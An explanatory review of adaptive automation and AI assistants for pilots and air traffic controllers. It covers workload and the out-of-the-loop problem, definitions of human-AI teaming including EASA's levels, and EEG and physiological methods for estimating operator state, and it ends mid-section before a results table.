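# AI assistants that adapt to their operators in safety-critical work, and whether that makes them teammates

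## Why assistants are made to adapt to the operator

A state-adaptive assistant is a computer system that changes how much it helps a person based on an estimate of how busy, tired, stressed or attentive they are at the moment. Engineers build such assistants for pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers, whose mistakes can kill people. Researchers often call the assistant a teammate of the operator, and call ordinary automation a tool. The idea of adapting help to the operator is about fifty years old. It arose because people who leave a task to a machine tend to be slow to take it back when the machine fails.

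An en-route controller directs aircraft between airports across one block of airspace, called a sector. Early in a shift, the sector might hold a handful of aircraft and leave the controller time to spare. An hour later it is full. Keeping the aircraft safely apart is hard work, and each one also brings chores, such as giving the pilot a new transponder code (the number by which radar recognises the aircraft), assigning a standard arrival route, passing on routine weather information and getting the flight ready for the neighbouring sector. An assistant offers on screen to handle some of these chores until the traffic thins. The controller accepts, but still makes every decision that affects the distance between aircraft. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) lists chores of this kind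 as candidates for CODA, a European prototype assistant for controllers, to handle.

Why not let the machine do the chores all day? The answer depends on what happens to people who have too little to do.

### Workload, awareness and falling out of the loop

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes its relation to performance as an upside-down U, with people performing best at moderate workload. Errors increase under overload, when the task needs more capacity than the operator has. They also increase under underload, when the operator gets bored and attention drifts. Three former controllers whom Marsman, Lingam and colleagues consulted for *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* similarly thought that some stress makes a controller more efficient. So an assistant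 should not simply cut workload as far as it can.

(The concept is slipperier than the curve suggests. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, call it arguably the most invoked multidimensional construct in their field, and they also find that researchers are still uncertain how to characterise it.)

Overload does harm partly by reducing situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A controller with good situation awareness sees two aircraft at the same height, understands that their routes cross, and foresees that they will be too close in a few minutes. An overloaded controller may see both aircraft without realizing that their routes cross.

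Automation can also reduce situation awareness. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which an operator who has been watching automation instead of doing the task takes over slowly or badly when the automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Lost skill, complacency and poorer feedback were possible causes, but the results suggested that the main cause was the shift from actively working on information to passively receiving it. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) consider the problem closely related to mind wandering, the drift of thought towards matters unrelated to the task.

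Even a short delay in stepping in can matter. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes an estimate that a fighter pilot who watches the automation continuously can step in within about a second, while one who is busy elsewhere needs several seconds because he must first work out what has gone wrong. In many situations the aircraft would be lost in that time. So the pilot keeps watching, and the automation does not free his attention as it should. When events unfold more slowly, the problem is more often that operators do not understand the failure. *Human control of AI systems* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 as cases in which operators could neither tell why their systems had failed nor work out how to recover.

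When Parasuraman and colleagues reviewed the laboratory evidence that people do worse when they only monitor a task than when they perform it, that evidence was surprisingly thin. In one experiment, people who only monitored a tracking task were slower to notice a sudden change in its behaviour than people who were also steering. In another, where the task was to assign customers to queues, the monitors did better than those doing the task. But the second experiment was clearly flawed, because the monitors were watching replays of their own earlier session and may have recognised the hard cases.

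### What a fixed amount of automation costs

A broader meta-analysis in 2014 covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when the machine does more of a given stage of the work or when its help moves to a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Slides hosted by NASA illustrate this with a collision-avoidance aid. At the low end, it displays all the nearby traffic. At a higher degree, it displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. Higher still, it offers a choice ("climb or turn left"), and at the high end it commands "climb".

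The meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical). The average tau across studies was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. This pattern is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall farther.

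Reduced workload is the usual reason for automating, but it was the least certain result. Tau was −0.24, just short of statistical significance, and two of the twelve studies found a strong effect in the opposite direction. The trade-off between routine performance and recovery was much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six studies that covered both kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The trade-off may be steeper there because people stay better informed when they choose an action than when they approve one.

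These figures show the direction of the effect but little about its size, because the analysis recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis, which three of them had helped to write, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept that the simulator study found no effect of the degree of automation ("DOA") but deny that it properly tested the trade-off. The drawback of automation is therefore fairly well established for laboratory tasks but disputed for experts in a real control room.

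### Letting the amount of automation vary

If a fixed amount of automation improves routine performance but makes recovery worse, one option is to vary the amount. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, sorts systems by who changes the amount.

- Static automation has a share of the work that designers set in advance. A conventional autopilot is static: the pilot can switch it on or off, but it does the same job whether the pilot is calm or swamped.
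- Adaptable automation leaves the share to the operator, who raises or lowers it as the flight goes on. The drawback is that choosing a level is itself a task, and it falls due exactly when the pilot is busiest.
- Adaptive automation changes its own share during operation, taking on more when the pilot is overloaded and giving work back when the pilot has too little to do.

In some systems, either the operator or the machine can start a change. Ballas (1992) describes one of the simplest adaptive systems, in which a pilot has two tasks. When one gets harder, the computer takes over the other, and when the difficulty passes, the pilot goes back to doing both.

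Parasuraman and colleagues argued for automation that adapts to the pilot. In their account, the pilot does the task by hand when workload is moderate, which maintains skill and awareness, and gets help only when workload peaks. This keeps workload from becoming too low or too high. They also pointed out that pilots differ, and that automation designed for the average pilot wastes the abilities of a very good one. But they acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated the approach reliably "in the laboratory, simulator, or cockpit".

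An adaptive system can work without information about the operator, and Ballas's example could run on task difficulty alone. A state-adaptive assistant needs that information, which it uses in a three-step loop. First, it monitors signals such as brain activity, heart rate or eye movements, usually together with facts about the task such as the number of aircraft in the sector. Next, it uses this data to estimate the operator's state, for example that a controller is close to overload. Then it adapts, by offering to take the transponder codes or by taking them. The help changes the controller's workload, the sensors pick up the change, and the loop starts again.

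Miller and Dorneich (2006) point out in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* that an assistant relying only on the operator's physical signs of strain would hand work back too early. Once the assistant has taken over half the work, those signs reflect only the half the operator still does. The assistant would treat the reduced strain as a drop in demand and return the work, even though the sector was as full as before. They conclude that the system has to track the demands of the task separately from the state of the person.

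### From the Pilot's Associate to 2026

Parasuraman and colleagues trace adaptive automation to work that the engineer Rouse published in 1976. Rouse later recalled that pilots' early comments, in 1974 and 1975, "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". In the same decade, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on a "biocybernetic" channel between pilot and aircraft, an early proposal for feeding physiological signals to a machine.

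The first big attempt to build something was the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate. As Miller and Dorneich tell it, Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas each received a contract of about $40 million in 1985 to develop a computer associate for single-seat fighters, and by 1991 both had demonstrated one on a full simulated mission. The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for attack and scout helicopters, which cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 after a year of test flights in a modified Apache. By a conservative estimate, more than fifteen programmes in at least five countries had spent $240 million on the concept by 2006. (Miller and Dorneich count Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Office, as the most widely deployed associate of all.)

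These systems mostly inferred what the pilot was trying to do from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities, not from measurements of the pilot's body. They then rearranged displays, suggested plans or, with permission, operated sensors, communications and even weapons. The designers deliberately chose the word "associate" over "assistant", "coach" and "drone" because they wanted a subordinate that shared the pilot's goals and was competent enough to start tasks on its own or interrupt. Much of what was later said about AI teammates was already part of this idea of an associate.

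Augmented cognition, the research programme that Miller and Dorneich compare with the associates, reversed this approach by putting physiological sensing at the centre and using the result mostly to change what the display showed. Miller and Dorneich thought this lost some of the pilot's ability to instruct the system. A pilot could tell some of the later associates that he had no intention of attacking and wanted no more help with it, but they saw little provision for such instructions in augmented cognition. They had worked on these systems themselves and offer the comparison as opinion, but their main lesson came from practice. In realistic settings, pilots were often unwilling to use an associate that they could not control or at least override.

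Assistants of 2025 and 2026 draw on both lines of work, and on language models. CODA combines physiological signals with traffic data. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) guides pilots through preflight procedures. It estimates workload from light sensors on the pilot's head that track blood oxygen in the brain, and a language model chooses how to present the next instruction. Causse, Imbert and colleagues review about ten such systems, including several of their own, in *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (2025). One motive they report is new. Airlines and manufacturers are interested in flying with smaller crews, and a pilot flying alone has no colleague to notice that he is struggling.

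The older motive, protecting pilots from information overload, also persists. In 1995 Bruce Tenney, director of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, justified the program by saying that the Army was good at generating information but a pilot could absorb only so much of it in a short time. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference much the same about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that fighter pilots are to direct from their own cockpits. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We risk drowning people in the data." The Air Force has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. The number each pilot will have to manage is unsettled, and past proposals have ranged from three to eight. Cropsey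 called for better tools and an interface as simple to use as a phone's, but in the remarks Trevithick reports, he did not propose measuring the pilot's state.

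## What definitions require of an AI teammate

Researchers and regulators have proposed several definitions of an AI teammate. Most involve a shared goal, separate roles and some ability for the person and the AI to adjust to each other. Few mention operator state, meaning how busy, tired, stressed or attentive the person is.

### Roles, interdependence and a shared goal

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military AI from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, takes its definition of a team from research on human teams. It defines a team as a group whose members depend on one another, have their own roles and responsibilities, and pursue a common goal. An AI system can join such a group if it takes on a role and can work interdependently with the others.

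Interdependence is the main criterion in this definition. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but the committee does not count these as team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding with the soldier. By the same test, several people who report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. For an air traffic controller and an assistant, interdependence would mean that each one's next step depends on what the other has done. If the assistant prepares some flights for the neighbouring sector, the controller has to know which ones, and the assistant has to track which flights the controller is keeping.

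The committee also asks for a degree of autonomy. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because the committee defines autonomy in terms of who is free to take a particular action without waiting for whom. Space hardware that enters "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions on board has high autonomy over that one action.

The definition doesn't require the AI to resemble a person or have equal standing. The committee treats control separately from team membership, and reports that researchers in the field generally want a human in charge, for ethical and practical reasons. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* uses nearly the same definition, people and AI agents working interdependently towards shared objectives, and likewise denies that "teammate" implies human-like agency. It defines a successful team as one that achieves complementarity, meaning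 that people and AI together get results that neither could improve on alone, but many teams would not meet that standard.

This definition may be too broad. McCarthy (2023) put the title question of *Tools or Teammates?* to an online group of human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines. Christopher Miller, co-author of the 2006 comparison between the pilots' associates and augmented cognition, replied that one could describe a lever and its user as having different roles and a common goal, but that he doesn't tend to think of a lever as a teammate. He thinks the word becomes useful as a machine's behaviour grows more complex and more independent, so that teammate status comes in degrees. McCarthy draws a sharper line, calling technology that needs human supervision a tool. He would begin to call a system a teammate once it can make its own decisions within some domain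 and also coordinate and cooperate.

*Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* sets a stricter test. It classes a machine that produces an output for a person to accept or reject as merely assisting. Collaboration starts when information flows both ways and each side changes what it does in response. The lever fails this test, and so do many systems that their makers advertise as partners.

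An AI can also satisfy the definition and still be a bad teammate. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which a synthetic teammate joined a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate with the human members in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what information they would need, so they had to ask for it, which delayed processing targets. The people then adopted the synthetic teammate's habits, and eventually coordination broke down across the whole crew.

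The committee thinks that coordinating like a top basketball team would require an AI to have "a very deep model of its human teammates", including how their condition varies from day to day. It calls this "likely an optimistic goal". On this account, an excellent team would need an AI that tracks its operators' state, but an AI can be on the team without doing so.

### What a "team player" has to do

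Other researchers have focused on behaviour. In 2004 Klein and colleagues set out what automation would have to do to be a "team player", and Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, summarised such requirements in McCarthy's thread. The machine has to keep to a "basic compact", a usually unspoken commitment to work together and keep coordination from breaking down. It has to support, or at least not obscure, common ground, which is the knowledge each party can assume the other has. It must also be observable, predictable and directable, so that the operator can see what it is doing, foresee what it will do next, and redirect it.

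The National Academies committee lists three tenets that NASA researchers proposed for teams of people and autonomous systems. People and automation should communicate their goals and reasons to each other, the automation should make clear what it is doing and why, and the interface should let the operator direct how the work is divided as conditions change. The last tenet is hard for many adaptive assistants to meet, because it fits adaptable automation, where the operator sets the machine's share of the work, better than adaptive automation. An assistant that silently took chores from a busy controller would violate it, but would probably comply if it offered to take them and waited for an answer.

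A later taxonomy, HACO (human-AI collaboration), has six tenets: context awareness, goal awareness, effective communication, proactiveness, predictability and observability. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, sums them up as ways of keeping everyone "on the same page". He explains context awareness in terms of the inputs an AI is responding to and how it interprets them, using weather along a flight's route as his example. He does not mention the pilot's condition there, although operator state could count as context.

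### The European levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote the definitions most likely to affect which systems reach a cockpit. Kirwan, of Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, describes six categories in the agency's guidance.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Gives machine-learning support of a kind already in use |
| 1B | Acts as a cognitive assistant, comparable to advanced automation |
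| 2A | Cooperates, completing tasks when the operator asks |
| 2B | Collaborates, taking the initiative, carrying out tasks and negotiating with people |
| 3A | Runs the operation while a person oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation with no possibility of human intervention |

An older and better-known scale, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, ranks systems by how much the computer decides, in ten steps from offering no help to ignoring the human. EASA's distinction between 2A and 2B depends more on how the human and the computer work together.

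At Level 2A, cooperation, the AI helps the user reach the user's own goal. It follows "a predefined task-allocation pattern" and reports back on what it has decided or done. The user and the AI don't need to share an understanding of the situation, and communication is not essential. At Level 2B, collaboration, the two work jointly on a shared goal. They must be able to share situation awareness and "to readjust strategies and task allocation in real time", and communication is essential. Kirwan places the important threshold between these two levels. One can argue that AI below it is just more automation. When he wrote, no civil aviation system in service was above the threshold, since none could share tasks with pilots on its own initiative, negotiate, make trade-offs and change priorities.

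Two prototypes from HAIKU, the European research project behind Kirwan's paper, show how he applies the levels. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant orders take-offs and landings at airports with one runway. If an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected, the assistant may move that landing ahead of a waiting departure, and it explains the change if the controller asks. If the controller does nothing for a short while, the new order takes effect. Kirwan rates the assistant 2A, although this is the sixth step of ten on Sheridan's scale, where the human has a limited time to veto.

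The other prototype, COMBI, helps a crew choose a new airport when bad weather rules out both the destination and the planned alternative. It weighs factors such as remaining fuel, runway characteristics and how easily passengers could finish their journeys, and suggests up to three airports in under a minute, while crews doing this unaided can take 12 to 15 minutes. The crew can question the suggestions factor by factor and then choose. COMBI never diverts the aircraft itself, so in one sense it has less freedom than the runway assistant, but Kirwan places it higher, on the border between 2A and 2B, because there is some negotiation between the pilots and the system.

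The law on this is still unsettled. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, links the new rules to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* explains that they cover AI assistance and human-AI teaming, and that the group that helped draft them included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

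Public comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to them as of 10 September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Although the rules for teaming are still a draft, EASA issued a new version of its concept paper in June 2026 that extends its work beyond teaming to Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

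Kirwan doubts that sound principles and policies will be enough. When glass cockpits replaced dials with screens, a run of "automation-assisted accidents" followed, and he thinks AI is moving too fast for the industry to learn from experience in the traditional way. His paper therefore turns seventy years of human factors research into 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Their scope is wider than a regulator's because they include staff competence and well-being. Design teams tried the requirements on three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower, and found them usable at different stages of design. These trials were a fair test of whether engineers can work with the requirements, but they didn't show whether the resulting systems are safer.

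### Tool or teammate

Some researchers object to the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objection the National Academies committee quotes, accepts that a perfect teammate or sidekick sounds appealing, but asks whether designers can deliver one, "or will users be misled, deceived, and disappointed?" He prefers terms such as supertools, tele-bots or active appliances. These make it clearer that the system serves people's goals and that people remain in control, and they can still convey that the system is helpful. Groom and Nass made similar points in 2007, as did Klein, Feltovich and Woods in 2005. Klein also set out requirements for a "team player", but Rayo notes that some researchers think a machine can be a team player without being a teammate.

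The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance also advises against personifying AI. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, an engineering researcher who replied to McCarthy, warns that giving a self-driving car a human name and voice can make people trust it more and think it more competent, even though it drives no better. She also argues that seeing a machine as human and seeing a person as less than human lie on the same spectrum, so adding a humanlike agent, even for a single interaction, may create openings for people to treat human teammates unfairly or rudely.

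Kirwan describes a double bind over blame for pilots and controllers. After an accident, a court may ask those who followed an AI's advice why they did not see that it was faulty, and those who rejected the advice why they did not follow it. No court can prosecute the AI, whereas a human co-pilot can answer for his own part in an accident. Calling the AI a "teammate" can suggest that it shares responsibility in a way the law does not currently provide for.

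The National Academies committee conceded a lot to Shneiderman, writing in 2022 that AI systems fell "substantially short" of what an effective teammate must do. But it considered the criteria a useful goal for development, and it argued that the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable. It answered the objection that only people can be teammates by pointing to animals. Militaries have long worked with birds and mammals. The response to the 2021 collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, combined people, trained search dogs and drones, and nobody expected the dogs to search the way people would. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies teams, suggests in McCarthy's thread that machine teammates are best thought of "as members of another species".

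The example of the dog is a good answer to anyone who thinks a teammate must be human or the equal of a human, but a weaker answer to Shneiderman. Handlers train with their dogs for a long time, and most people have a rough idea of what a dog can do. A controller who meets a new assistant described as a teammate has no such background, and may well expect from it what they would expect from a person.

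One could measure how much harm this does. The National Academies committee proposes an "over-promise rate", the fraction of situations in which people and the AI work on a task together and the AI falls short of what they expected. Designers can lower the rate by improving the system or by lowering expectations. If Shneiderman is right, the rate should be higher in a group told that the assistant is a teammate than in a group told that the same assistant is a tool.

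"Tool" can mislead too. Rayo argues that once a machine takes in data and presents a conclusion, it changes how the people around it notice and interpret events, unlike a hammer. A designer who believes he is building a tool may overlook this. Stephen Gilbert, another contributor to the thread, thinks neither label is much use and that people instead need an accurate idea of what the agent can do for them and to them. Miller is more resigned and would allow "teammate" because users regularly treat complex machines as teammates whatever researchers call them.

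Shneiderman and the committee disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since both want the human in charge and the machine helpful. The committee defends the teammate metaphor mainly as useful to researchers and designers, whereas Shneiderman worries about what users will believe. Both could be right, because the word "teammate" may help an engineer list requirements and still mislead a pilot.

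### Does adapting to operator state make a teammate?

Sensing the operator's state is not enough to make a system a teammate. A drowsiness alarm in a car adapts in a minimal sense, because it estimates whether the driver is falling asleep and sounds a warning if so. It arguably has a role (keeping watch) and shares a goal with the driver, but the same could be said of Miller's lever. The driver either heeds the warning or ignores it. The alarm takes on none of the driving and cannot use what the driver knows to change its approach. Under the mutual-adjustment test it is therefore assistance, and it falls far short of EASA's Level 2B.

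Better sensing can bring an assistant closer to being a teammate without making it one. FOCUS, another HAIKU prototype, supports a lone pilot who has been startled, for example by a lightning strike. It detects the startle from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then tracks the pilot's eyes, compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires attention, and highlights the right part of the display. Once the pilot has looked there, FOCUS moves on to the next step, and the pilot can cancel it on regaining control. Kirwan counts FOCUS among HAIKU's more team-oriented projects, but he also calls it "effectively AI-supported adaptive automation". It responds to the pilot from moment to moment, but does so to bring the pilot back to a standard procedure, and his description includes no negotiation over priorities like that with COMBI.

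An assistant that reallocates tasks by operator state has a much stronger claim to being a teammate. For example, it might estimate that a controller is close to overload, take over the transponder codes, and return them when the strain eases. The two then have distinct roles and are interdependent, because each has to keep track of who is doing what. Such an assistant would plausibly meet the National Academies' definition. EASA's levels are harder to apply. The division of work changes in real time, as 2B requires, but if the designers wrote the rule for changing it beforehand, the assistant is also following a predefined pattern, as in 2A. The rest of the wording favours 2A, because an assistant that only reallocates tasks at a threshold does not work out a strategy with the controller and need not share the controller's understanding of the traffic.

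Suppose the assistant's trigger, the signal that makes it change its help, were the number of aircraft in the sector instead of estimated workload. If nothing else changed, the assistant would still take the same chores and give them back in the same way. The roles, the interdependence, the shared goal and its place in EASA's levels would also stay the same. So if the assistant was a teammate, sensing workload was not what made it one.

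An assistant that counts aircraft may even meet the "team player" requirements better than one that estimates workload from heart rate or brain activity. A controller can see traffic building up and foresee when the first assistant will step in. The second is harder to predict because the controller can't see its estimate unless the assistant displays it. Sensing workload is therefore not enough to make an assistant a good team player, though designers could partly fix the problem by having it show the estimate or ask before acting.

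The remaining case is a capable assistant that does not sense its operator's state. A more advanced COMBI, for example, could discuss a diversion with the crew, propose who should do what, and revise its plan when the captain objects, using only flight data and what the crew tell it. Such a system would have a role, a shared goal and interdependence with the crew. It could also share situation awareness and readjust the plan and the division of work as 2B requires. So under these definitions, sensing operator state is not necessary either.

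The "Big Five", a well-known theory of human teamwork that Kirwan also reviews, provides a reasonable objection to this conclusion. In this theory, good teams depend on mutual performance monitoring and back-up behaviour, along with leadership, adaptability and team orientation. An assistant that watches only the work, and not the pilot, might seem unable to notice when the pilot is struggling and step in. But the theory requires members to monitor performance, and struggling often shows in the work itself, through a missed radio call or a half-finished checklist. Human colleagues step in on that sort of evidence, and they can also ask. The objection is stronger when strain builds up without visible mistakes, because the assistant would then learn of the trouble late.

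A second objection draws on the aviation researcher Charles Billings, who in the 1990s listed nine principles for human-centred automation, including that automated systems must be able to monitor the human. Billings meant these principles for all cockpit automation, so following them would make an autopilot better without making it a teammate.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes a framework, proposed by Xu in 2022, that comes closest of the definitions to making state-sensing necessary. Under its principle of two-way interaction, people and AI should recognise each other's physiological, cognitive, emotional and other states and adapt accordingly, while people keep leadership and control. One of its applications is a large airliner flown by one pilot with an AI co-pilot. Anyone who adopts this framework has grounds for treating an assistant that doesn't sense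 its operator's state as an incomplete partner. But because the recognition has to be mutual, an assistant that tracks its pilot's state closely satisfies only half of the principle if the pilot doesn't know what the assistant is doing or how confident it is.

CODA, the European prototype for controllers, estimates a controller's state and can take over tasks in response. Most systems that researchers describe as teammates can do no more than this, but CODA's designers call human-AI teaming a "design horizon" and do not claim that CODA has reached it.

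## Estimating the operator's state

No sensor measures mental workload directly, so a state-adaptive assistant must infer it from signals that tend to change with it. The assistant records the signals, cleans them, condenses them into a few dozen numbers and adjusts those numbers to the individual. It then passes them to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. The classifier outputs a state, such as "high workload", often with a confidence value. Published accuracies above 80% are common, but accuracy usually drops a good deal on people who were not in the training data.

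### From the sensor to the estimate

Assistants can estimate an operator's state of mind from several kinds of signal, but each signal is also affected by unrelated factors.

| Signal | What it can indicate | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, from electrodes on the scalp (EEG) | Mental effort, drowsiness | Blinks, jaw and neck muscles, loose electrodes |
| Heart rate and its variation from beat to beat | Effort, stress | Physical exertion, breathing, caffeine |
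| Skin conductance, which rises with sweating | Stress, startle | Heat, movement |
| Blinks, pupil size and gaze | Workload, fatigue, where attention is | Lighting, the layout of the display |
| Voice | Stress, fatigue | A cold, a poor radio link |
| Interaction logs, such as reaction times and unfinished entries | Overload, lapses of attention | Traffic, personal working style |

EEG (electroencephalography) gets much of the research attention because it follows brain activity from moment to moment, but laboratory caps are awkward to wear, with dozens of electrodes that are often wetted. Developers are trying to simplify the equipment. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, recorded 22 pilots in real flight with six dry electrodes. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* moved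 the electrodes into the ear and distinguished low from high workload with more than 70% accuracy in mental arithmetic and finger tapping, where guessing would give 50%. Using fewer electrodes may even improve predictions. Wong, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction*, trained separate models on different parts of the scalp, and models using only electrodes at the front of the head generally did better than those using the full set.

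Estimating an operator's state from their voice is at an earlier stage. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) describe a voice-controlled simulator of airport ground control they built to look for early signs of fatigue in controllers' speech.

The next step is to remove artefacts, meaning anything in the recording that did not come from the source of interest. EEG voltages range from a few to a few tens of millionths of a volt, and a blink produces a larger voltage. Wong and colleagues kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 45 cycles per second, which removes slow drift and much of the muscle noise. Filtering can't remove blinks because they overlap with the frequencies that matter. Analysts commonly use independent component analysis instead, which splits the recording into statistically independent sources,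 and discard those that look like eye or muscle activity. Haseeb and colleagues used artefact subspace reconstruction, which learns what clean data look like and rebuilds the stretches that deviate too far.

Laboratory researchers can also keep people still. In *DMG-GCN* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), participants kept their hands in a fixed position and could make only small finger movements. A working controller talks, types and turns to colleagues, and does so more when busy. Muscle noise then rises with workload, so a classifier may score well by detecting muscle activity. Other sensors have similar problems. In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pilots flew with a chest strap that recorded heart activity, and 91% of the recording windows were usable overall but only 87% during take-off.

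Software then cuts the cleaned signal into short windows and calculates features, numbers that summarise each window. *DMG-GCN* used three-second windows, with a new one starting every second. One of the oldest EEG features is the engagement index, which NASA researchers proposed in the 1990s:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

The index is beta/(alpha + theta), where each term is the strength of the EEG in one frequency band. Beta (13–30 cycles per second) tends to be stronger during intense mental work. Alpha (8–13) is strong when a person is awake but relaxed, and weakens with effort. Theta (4–8) is included as a sign of drowsiness. If a controller with a quiet sector has readings of 9 for beta, 10 for alpha and 8 for theta, the index is 9/18, or 0.5. When traffic builds up, beta rises to 10 and alpha falls to 6 while theta stays at 8, so the index rises to 10/14, about 0.71. But theta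 at the front of the head also tends to rise when a person has more to hold in memory. If theta rose to 12, the index would be 10/18, about 0.56, only slightly higher than in the quiet sector even though the controller was working much harder.

Some features need longer recordings than the task allows. A common measure of stress, which compares slow and fast variations in the heartbeat, has a recommended recording length of five minutes. A steep turn in Xu and colleagues' flights lasted 56 seconds on average. On segments that short, the measure had a reliability of 0.007, where 1 is perfect.

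The next step is to calibrate the readings to the individual. Xu and colleagues subtracted each pilot's own median from every reading and divided the result by a measure of that pilot's usual spread, so that a pilot with a naturally fast heartbeat would not look permanently stressed. They calculated the median and spread from the whole flight, which is possible only after landing. A live assistant would need a baseline from earlier in the shift or from a previous day.

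The classifier also has to learn from labelled examples, but nobody knows the true labels. Researchers either assume that a harder task means higher workload or ask people how hard they found it. Wong and colleagues used questionnaire ratings and divided each dataset into thirds, so "high workload" meant the top third of that dataset, which in an easy experiment could be far below overload. Xu and colleagues note that when people give a single rating twice, its reliability is typically about 0.75, which limits how well any classifier can match the ratings. Collecting ratings more often is also difficult. Grzeszczuk and colleagues report that even researchers who took part in a two-week experiment in a mock lunar base struggled to fill in short regular reports on their own condition.

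Many classifiers output a probability for each possible state, which serves as the confidence value. This value is useful only if it matches how often the state actually occurs. Of all the minutes the classifier rates as 70% likely to be overload, about 70% should be overload.

### One signal, many causes

People blink less as workload rises and more as they tire. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller’s Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation for the CODA assistant in which the researchers expected a long spell of heavy traffic to have both effects at once. The controllers' blink rates did not change, which the researchers attribute to the two effects cancelling out. That is plausible, but the rates would also have stayed the same if blinking tracked neither workload nor fatigue. Either way, an assistant that relied on blinks could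 not have told a tired, overloaded controller from one who was fresh and moderately busy.

EEG has a worse version of the same problem. Alpha activity falls and beta activity rises when workload goes up, but according to research that Cañas and colleagues review, the same can happen over a long, dull watch, as the person strains to stay attentive. An overloaded controller needs less to do and a bored one probably needs more, so an assistant that mistook one for the other would make matters worse. Adding facts about the task helps, since a count of the aircraft in the sector would usually show whether the controller was overloaded or bored.

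Differences between people can also be larger than the effect of workload. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies patterns of connections between brain regions in EEG recordings. It cites neuroscience research in which one person's patterns on two different tasks were often more alike than two people's patterns on the same task. A classifier trained on one controller therefore learns a lot that is true only of that controller.

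Even one person's EEG readings can change from day to day, since the electrodes sit slightly differently and the wearer may have slept badly. *SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework* describes a public dataset in which 15 people did the same set of flight-like tasks in three sessions, each a week apart. The data came from a 2021 competition to classify three levels of workload in a session that the classifier had not been trained on. In a retrospective the following year, the organisers reported that even the best entries were less than 60% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing.

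### How accurate the classifiers are

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the researchers divided their data. Some researchers shuffle short segments of all the recordings and test on a random portion. Neighbouring seconds of EEG are nearly identical, so the classifier is tested on data very close to its training data. A stricter method trains on everyone except one person, tests on that person, and repeats this for each person in turn. *Practical flow state detection* (2026), which used portable EEG headbands to detect absorbed concentration, reported 97% accuracy with random division and at most 82.75% on people left out of training.

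The table compares results on people whose earlier data the classifier had with results on new people. The figures for Xu and colleagues are F1 scores, which combine the share of a state's cases that the classifier found with how often it was right when it reported that state.
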